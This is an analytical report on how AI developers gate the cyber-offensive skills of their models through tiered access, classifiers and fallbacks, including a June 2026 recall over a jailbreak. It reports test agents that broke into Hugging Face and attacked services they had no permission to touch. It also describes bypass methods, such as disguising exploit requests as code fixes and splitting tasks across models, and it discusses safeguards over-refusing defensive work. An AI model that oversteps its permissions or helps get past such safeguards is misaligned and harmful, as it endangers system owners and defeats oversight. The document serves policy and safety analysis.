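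That fivefold increase overstates what the cyber training added, because it compares GPT-6 Cyber with the previous generation of general model. Much of the gain probably came with Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and Astra scored 100%, so a cyber version could not score higher. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with safeguards off, Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A fair test of the cyber training would give Astra, also with its safeguards off, the same kernel code, budget and researchers as GPT-6 Cyber.

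GPT-6 Cyber also stays within its instructions more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard assignment in an environment containing easily hacked services it has no permission to touch. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of those services in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. This makes accidents less likely when an honest researcher uses the model, but it does not stop a criminal who names the victim as the target.

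OpenAI's general models soon catch up with any extra skill the restricted versions have. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, and in July it released a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on the discovery and report test. GPT-5.6-Cyber came out on 10 August, and another general model, Astra, followed in September. OpenAI's models were already improving quickly before it made any cyber versions. Their scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

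OpenAI's design therefore has little effect on ordinary programmers, but it also withholds little cyber skill. The general model keeps its full programming ability. Its users mainly lose some help with exploits, and the safeguards block some of their harmless requests by mistake. In the published comparisons, the restricted version leads by about four points on CyberGym, had a split result in August and led on long tasks in November. Almost all other limits on general users come from the general model's safeguards.

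### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, but does not train a separate security model for it. It adjusts the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models according to the customer's tier. Google does something similar for vetted defenders, who can use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, as Shao reports. Until October Anthropic's programme had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then replaced it with three tiers:

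| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | organisations and individuals | none by default | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised break-in tests, exploit development | organisations | 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

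Customers can review code and patch known flaws without joining the programme. Exploit development becomes available only in the second tier, so Anthropic's main distinction is again between finding flaws and exploiting them. Some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, are banned in every tier.

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are on general sale, so approval changes only what those two models will do. For Mythos, the programme also controls who can use the model. Anthropic has one practical advantage over OpenAI because it doesn't have to train and test a new cyber model each time it improves the general one. However, it warns approved users that they may still meet refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

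### Checking the person asking

The case for basing control on identity is that a developer often can't tell a request's purpose from the request alone. A request to run an exploit on a live website could come from a tester hired by the owner or from a criminal. A developer that knows who is asking can loosen its safeguards for the tester and keep them tight for everyone else. It can also monitor approved users, hold them to legal commitments and withdraw their access.

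In principle, identity checks can also admit many more defenders than a hand-picked list. In April OpenAI planned to extend trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told Axios and other reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But in June only about 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI offered wide access to its general model with looser safeguards, but it was about as selective with its strongest cyber model as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview.

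Knowing who someone is does not establish whether they have permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access requires more confidence about the targets and whether the work is authorised. Anthropic asks companies' own red teams (staff who test their employer's systems by attacking them) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this still relies mostly on the applicant's word.

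Delay is the most immediate practical objection to trusted access. Attackers can start work on a published patch the same day, while a defender may still be waiting for approval. Anthropic says its two-week reviews for Red Team Access are running late because of high demand, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Approved customers can also wait for a new model. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group within Daybreak Red and promised it to the rest over the following weeks.

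A defender goes through the main review once, so an organisation that applies early already has access when an emergency comes. Anthropic also gives applicants for the higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it finishes the review. Much urgent defensive work, such as applying a patch or reviewing code, needs no special access. These points answer the objection fairly well for companies with a security team, but less well for a small company that discovers during an attack that it needs help the general model refuses to give.

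Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, because Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, however skilled they are, so they cannot get approval for exploit development. A small testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. These rules favour established firms, although outsiders also find serious flaws and often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters.

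Anthropic's rules still allow independent researchers to do a good deal. Defense Access explicitly includes open-source maintainers and people who report flaws for rewards, and it covers checking whether a vulnerability is real. One reason to treat individuals differently is that a company can require background checks, supply controlled devices and restrict network traffic, while a person working alone has nobody to do this for them. But Anthropic chose to exclude individuals from exploit work, and identity checks don't require this. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals for both Daybreak tiers, including Red. Anthropic could do the same for researchers with a public record of responsible work, perhaps with tighter monitoring.

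Trusted access also gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts. By OpenAI's figures, someone who took over a Daybreak Red account in August would have gained access to a model that complied with 95% of advanced requests, rather than one that complied with 1.5%. The thief would not need a jailbreak, and the requests would appear to come from a trusted customer.

Both companies have tightened account security in response to this kind of risk. OpenAI has required hardware security keys, small devices needed to log in, for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. By default, it accepts programmatic requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. At least every seven days, Anthropic's customers must replace the keys their software uses to reach its models. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks a user into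 giving up a password. Anthropic also requires data retention for most participants so that it can look for misuse.

These measures should stop most thefts that rely on a stolen password. They are weaker against an attacker who takes over an approved user's computer and works through an open session, or an employee who misuses their own access. Caps of 75 and 25 users reduce how many people at each organisation could do this, but they don't limit the number of organisations.

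## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with and without cyber safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two have the same weights, so only Fable 5's safeguards keep the general public from using the hacking skill that the Glasswing partners get with Mythos 5.

As with OpenAI's general models, the cyber knowledge doesn't have to be removed, so programmers can still draw on everything the model learned. Anthropic reported in its launch post that Stripe, a payments company, used Fable 5 to migrate a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. In sessions where the safeguards never triggered, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

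### From request to fallback

Anthropic (2026) describes a two-stage check in the model's system card. The first stage is a probe that searches the model's internal activations for patterns associated with hacking. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe takes little extra compute, and Anthropic applies it to all traffic.

When the probe flags something, the conversation goes to a classifier, which is a separate language model. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether Fable 5 may answer. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, versions of those exchanges altered to imitate likely jailbreaks, and attacks written by its automated testers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long, multi-step agent tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

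A probe should make some attacks harder to disguise. If a user presents an attack as a school exercise, a classifier that reads only the text may let it through. But Fable 5 still has to work out how the attack would go, and the probe reads the activations this produces. The classifier checks only the conversations that the probe flags, so the probe has to be very sensitive. It will therefore also flag harmless conversations, which the classifier then has to clear.

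The response to a block depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. A coding agent without a fallback can therefore stop in the middle of a job.

The probe might well flag a request to fix the server that crashes on long names, because the request involves a memory error. The classifier should then clear it, because Anthropic allows repairs to known flaws. If the user then asks for a name that makes the server run a command, that is exploit development, and the request should go to Opus 4.8, which has its own cyber safeguards and may refuse.

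Falling back to Opus 4.8 removes much of the exploit skill but much less of the skill at reproducing known flaws. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 of the 16 stages in ExploitBench, and Mythos 5 averaged 10.75. On CyberGym, which tests reproducing known flaws, Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The figures for finding new flaws conflict. Fable 5's system card lists Opus 4.8 as crashing 61.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, while Opus 5's card lists 38.5%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them probably counts the targets that did not crash.

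### Blocked categories and the safety margin

After a US export-control order took Fable 5 off sale for part of June, Anthropic published a four-category list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware and other malware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | block |
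| High-risk dual use | authorised break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | block |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to an attack | allow, apart from mistakes |

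Anthropic put vulnerability discovery in both dual-use categories. It wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other models could also find, but not the very complex ones that usually only top experts identify. This aim is sensible but hard to carry out, because when someone submits a file and asks what is wrong with it, nobody knows yet whether the worst flaw is a missing length check or something experts have missed for 16 years. A classifier can check the model's finished answer, but it would have to estimate which other models could have found the same flaw. The correct classification also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

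Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the practical solution as a safety margin. The classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safeguards score every request from 0 to 100 and the harmful ones score above 70. Anthropic would block everything above 70 without a margin, but might block everything above 40 with one. If a jailbreak lowers any score by 20 points, a request for an exploit that would have scored 85 drops to 65, which is still blocked with the margin but would get through without it. A request that would have scored 55 drops to 35 and gets through, but it was probably harmless.

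This harms people who use no tricks. A programmer whose code review request scores 50 gets blocked every time, even though it is well short of harmful.

### Attacks on the safeguards before launch

The safeguards stopped nearly all offensive work when nobody tried to evade them. In tests where they blocked requests outright instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The delay probably occurs because writing an exploit starts with the same steps as debugging.

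Anthropic and several outside groups then tried to get past the safeguards. They used tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked skill. In the bug bounties, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan paid people who found a way past the safeguards.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
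| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two more days | answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts | success on two of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no success |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days to adapt an earlier method | a Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
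| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. The automated attacker, which could go back and try again after a block as a real attacker would, gives the clearest comparison with earlier models. It completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under those models' ordinary safeguards, so the new safeguards were a large improvement.

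The bounties are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic's launch post reports more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but the system card shows that participants spent roughly that much time on the public contest, which targeted Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The classifier was the same, but each model needs its own probe. Anthropic acknowledges that participants also could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

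The safeguards seem to be better at stopping long attacks than single answers, which fits how Anthropic trained them. Long attacks are the greater danger because one person could run many at once. But the UK institute got answers about finding and exploiting flaws in only a few hours. A skilled attacker could use such answers as advice and do the rest by hand or with another model.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. That is a modest standard for a model that stays on sale for months, and it is enough only if the company quickly notices successful attacks and repairs the safeguards. To help with this, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Some companies will see this as another drawback, since it applies to all their work with the model, not just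 security requests.

### False alarms and ordinary programming

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Nearly all of these triggers are false positives, because harmless users vastly outnumber attackers.

Suppose there are one million sessions and one in 10,000 is malicious. Suppose also that the safeguards catch 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. These figures are assumptions, apart from the 5%, which treats Anthropic's upper limit as if it were the false-alarm rate. There are then 100 malicious sessions, of which the safeguards catch 99. There are 999,900 harmless sessions, of which they flag 49,995. The chance that a flagged session is malicious is

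$$\frac{99}{99 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.002$$

or about one in 500.

Catching more attackers would hardly change this, because only one is left to catch. Even if malicious sessions were ten times as common, only about one alarm in 50 would be genuine. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but in the original example, half of the alarms would be genuine only if the safeguards flagged about one harmless session in 10,000.

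Anthropic therefore can't treat an alarm as proof of bad intent. If it banned everyone who triggered one, it would lose about 500 honest customers for each attacker. Fallback makes false alarms easier to tolerate because honest customers still get an answer from a good model. It also lets Anthropic set a wide safety margin, which would be very hard to justify if every alarm meant a refusal.

The 5% also covers Fable 5's classifiers for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and for work on building frontier AI models. The rate for cybersecurity alone must therefore have been lower.

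The rate was probably higher than average for programmers, though, because they discuss things like memory errors, which most people who use a chatbot to write letters never mention. Programmers also have longer sessions, and each step can set off a false alarm. If each step independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, the safeguards would trigger in 1% of ten-step chats and 39% of 500-step programming jobs. Real false alarms are not independent, since some projects will set them off repeatedly and others never, but longer sessions are still more likely to have one. This matters because Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models is largest on long and complex tasks.

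Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult professional tasks, many of them in software engineering, provides some evidence that this happens in practice. When Anthropic ran it in July, Opus 4.8 took over wherever the classifiers blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5. Opus 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8, so switching to Opus 4.8 partway through a task is a serious loss. Fable 5's score therefore understates what the model can do, and some of Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 may come from Fable 5's stricter classifiers.

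Fable 5 returned after the June recall with an additional classifier, and Anthropic acknowledged that it flagged harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks."

The blogger thezvi defends the trade in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that ordinary customers were never going to get Mythos 5, so the realistic alternative to being sent to Opus 5% of the time was to use Opus all the time. This is convincing for most programmers, especially since Opus 4.8 stayed on sale on the same terms. It is less convincing for somebody who maintains an encryption library or a login system, because they might set off the classifiers constantly and would then have Fable 5 mainly for the work least related to security.

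### Allowing searches of source code

Anthropic relaxed the safeguards with Opus 5 on 24 July. According to the system card, its safeguards are the same as Fable 5's, except that any customer can use it to search source code for vulnerabilities. The classifiers still block exploit writing, authorised penetration testing and searches for vulnerabilities in binaries.

Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In the example above, that would reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.75% and the number of false alarms from about 50,000 to 7,500. One alarm in 77 would then be genuine.

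Source-code searches may not have caused 85% of Fable 5's interventions, because Opus 5 also has a narrower safety margin. But many harmless requests must closely resemble such a search. If a developer blocks "find the vulnerabilities in this file" and adds a margin around it, the margin will also cover "review this file", "why does this crash?" and much other daily work.

On 1 September Anthropic extended the permission to its strongest general model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic tested the new safeguards on security-related sessions that a grader had judged purely defensive, all taken from its older Opus models. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 had. It still blocked more than Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

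Fable 5.1 still fell back to Opus 4.8, the safer choice, even though Opus 5 was by then better at programming. When the main model improves but the fallback model stays the same, each false alarm causes a larger drop in capability.

### Source code, binaries and crashes

Anthropic separates source code from binaries because defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. This distinction works fairly well for closed-source commercial software, but not for open-source software such as Linux, Firefox or FFmpeg, whose source code anyone can download. An attacker can ask Fable 5.1 to search those programs as easily as a maintainer can.

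The rule also excludes some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check the software in a medical device but has only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that people can have innocent reasons for such a check and blocks it anyway. Malware analysis remains allowed, although it usually also means studying a binary, so the classifiers have to distinguish two uses of the same reverse-engineering skill.

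Anthropic's policy allows Fable 5.1 to identify a flaw and write an input that demonstrates it, but not to develop a working exploit. In the server example, the model could point out the missing length check and supply the overlong name that triggers the crash, but should not turn the crash into control of the machine. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on 24 files that each contained a known vulnerability. It got the model to identify the flaws and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrate them, but it never got a working exploit. These demonstrations help maintainers but also give attackers a starting point, though attackers still have to build the exploit.

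Getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone appears to be difficult. Trajectory Labs failed to get one in about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. In four sessions, the testers did get one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little. But the testers were reproducing exploits for publicly documented flaws, so the result may not carry over to new flaws, where a stronger model's help would be more useful.

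### What Anthropic gave up

Forty-five days after launching Fable 5 with limits on vulnerability discovery, Anthropic released a model without those limits for source code. The company seems to have conceded that a developer can't block such discovery without also blocking too much ordinary programming. The earlier rule was meant to block only searches for flaws that other models would miss, but it also blocked a large fraction of the easier searches.

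Anthropic mainly argues that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, a view long held among security professionals and in the US government. On this account, Anthropic allowed the searches because they do more good than harm, whether or not a classifier could have identified them.

Blocking Fable 5.1 from searching source code for vulnerabilities would also have inconvenienced its customers while denying attackers almost nothing, because Opus 5 could already do those searches for anyone. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5.1 crashed 78.7% of the targets, about the same as Opus 5 and Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 5 at building exploits. It took full control of 17 targets in that test, about four times as many as Opus 5, and built full Firefox exploits in 245 of 250 trials, nearly twice as many. Withholding that level of skill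 still denied attackers something they could not buy from Anthropic in another model.

All these explanations probably played a part, and they lead to the same policy. Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities in source code as part of general coding, and it uses the classifiers to block exploits and searches of binaries. OSS-Fuzz counts only memory crashes, so Mythos 5.1 may still be better than Opus 5 at finding subtle logic errors. Customers of Fable 5.1 now have access to any such advantage too.

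### Mythos behind a product and the November models

Anthropic also sells the results of the unrestricted model without selling access to it. Since 21 August, large business customers have been able to scan their code for vulnerabilities with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users receive a list of findings, each with a severity rating and a suggested patch, but cannot give Mythos instructions. A person has to approve every patch.

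This is a stronger barrier than a classifier against anyone who wants an exploit, because there is no conversation to jailbreak. It does less to limit discovery. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, but a copy of an open-source project could look much like a company's own code, and the findings would be useful to an attacker. The main protection is that the customers are businesses with accounts and contracts. The limitation for programmers is that Claude Security does only one job, so they go back to whichever models their company can already use when they start work on a fix.

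On 9 November Anthropic replaced both versions but kept the split. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new versions as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Security teams apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so approved customers pay nothing extra for fewer restrictions.

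## The June 2026 recall of Fable 5 over requests to find and fix flaws

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government issued an order that forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Researchers at Amazon had got past the model's cyber safeguards with requests that looked like ordinary programming. The dispute that followed was largely about whether those requests counted as hacking.

### Eighteen days offline

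Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance and met no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week, found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the matter reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the cyber skills of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies also called senior officials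 that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use them. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

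Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout. Programmers who had moved to Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8, though it was clearly weaker at long and complex work. The vetted partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws, lost access to it for at least two weeks.

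### Why the wording does not reveal the purpose

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

Nobody can tell from a request to fix code whether it is part of an attack. In the server example, the user doesn't mention hacking, but the model must identify the missing length check to add it, and the repaired code shows where the flaw was. The server's owner would install the repair, but someone else who had downloaded the code could send the same request, get the same answer, and look for companies that still run the old version.

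The difference lies in who the user is, whether they are responsible for the software, and what they later do with the answer, none of which appears in the text of the request. Having a classifier also read the model's answer doesn't help much, because a good repair looks the same whoever asked for it. An AI developer could demand proof that the user owns the code, which might work for a company's private software but would not work for open-source projects, where strangers often contribute repairs.

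Anthropic's categories have the same problem, because a request to fix whatever is wrong could turn out to be a benign repair or a high-risk search for vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) thought the affair absurd, arguing that coding models exist to fix bugs and that security holes are the most important ones.

The one exploit demonstration looks more like attack work, but maintainers want such demonstrations too.

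### What weaker models could do

Anthropic later checked whether any of this had required Fable 5. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with public weights, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

Kimi K2.7 is the most significant of these because anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards, and no American order could withdraw it. An attacker could therefore have used it throughout the 18 days to do what the Amazon report demonstrated.

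Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an enormous commercial interest in the result, but there is some outside support for it. Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that the flaws were either already publicly known or planted by the researchers, and that other capable models have the same ability.

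More seriously, the comparison shows only that the flaws in the report were easy to find, and a bypass that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8 at crashing programs in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, so it had additional skill that a bypass might expose. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class models. A convincing test of that claim would apply the same technique to code whose flaws Mythos 5 had found and the weaker models had missed.

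### The government's concern

David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that the jailbreak breached the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber skill of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had described as too dangerous for general release. Sacks thought a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon had to be considered serious.

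This argument has some force, because someone who gets fully past Fable's safeguards has access to Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same few flaws, since bypassing its safeguards would expose less capability. Three days after the launch, officials also couldn't know how much of Fable's safeguards the bypass could defeat. If they believed it might defeat them all, going without the product for a few weeks would have seemed a minor loss.

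The government had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for Mythos access, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

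Semafor reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak.

The order also covered Mythos 5, possibly because of these worries about foreign access. The jailbreak can't be the reason, because a partner who already has Mythos 5 gains nothing by getting past Fable's safeguards.

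An export control was an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, because it restricts users by nationality and an American criminal can type the same requests as a foreign one. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Four members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the facts behind a finding of "military intelligence end use", which they understood the rule to require. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

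### Anthropic's objection and the experts' appeal

The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Sacks says the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat, while an official described hours of conversation earlier that day. Anthropic evidently thought the bypass too minor to justify a withdrawal. But a fix within 90 minutes was not realistic, since training and testing a new classifier took most of the rest of the month.

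Anthropic objected mainly to the standard, arguing that if one narrow bypass justifies a recall, every developer would have to stop releasing new models. It had said at launch that it could not make a model impervious to jailbreaks and doubted anyone else could. It planned to keep bypasses narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to catch those that succeeded. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

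The objection is persuasive if the bypass was narrow. On 12 June the government had mainly Anthropic's word for that, after a very short review. Anthropic could fairly answer that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence of anything worse.

Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June. In the letter, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories concede that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities but deny that they are uniquely good. They also note that Fable 5's safeguards became a joke among security workers on launch day because the model refused basic defensive tasks.

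The letter seems to be right about the skill that the Amazon report demonstrated, but it goes too far when it generalizes to all Mythos-class models. With safeguards off, these models were well ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at building exploits. The government had good reason to keep that skill from the public, but the Amazon researchers had not shown that anyone could access it.

Moussouris argued that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day, and that nobody can remove a model's ability to give it without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added controls on "intrusion software" in language so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years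 negotiating exemptions for defenders.

Some critics of the order still wanted the government to have the power to restrict exports of frontier models. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that such restrictions may sometimes be warranted, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned the motive for the order, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The administration and the company had been fighting since the winter over military use of Claude. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order.

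### The new classifier and its price

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic worked with the government to train another classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the technique does get through, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

That second statement matters because attackers can try again. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded, and each attempt were independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

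$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Someone making 100 attempts in a row would also give Anthropic's monitoring many chances to detect them. The bigger uncertainty is how often the classifier would stop someone who asked in a different way, because the figure covers only one specific technique.

The classifier changed who could use the skill and under what conditions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could still find the flaws, and a later bypass could give users access to the same abilities as this one had.

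Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. Given the 99% figure, she seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking it. But she was right about the drawback, since false alarms in routine coding and debugging increased. Anthropic did not say by how much, so outsiders can't weigh that drawback properly. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that shut out defenders and waste computing power.

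Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found every flaw in the Amazon report. A blocked user could plausibly have got the same help with those flaws from Opus 4.8, if its own safeguards allowed it. The classifier did restrict help with finding any flaws that Fable 5 could find but Opus 4.8 could not, and the government's worry was most reasonable for those flaws.

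Anthropic kept this protection only briefly. It allowed source-code searches in Opus 5 six weeks after the order, and later in Fable 5.1, so it was openly selling the kind of help that had led to the recall.

The recall had a more lasting effect on how Anthropic releases models. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a general release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, which would make officials less likely to hear of one first from an investor.

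### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Software flaws have had one for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal for rating jailbreaks on CVSS. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners helped with the draft.

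The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may not lower this level but may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic defines the axes roughly as in the middle column below. The last column applies them to the Amazon report.

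| Axis | What it measures | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | zero, because weaker public models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | probably low, because the attacker would still have most of the work to do |
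| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can learn the technique | high, because programmers constantly ask models to fix code |

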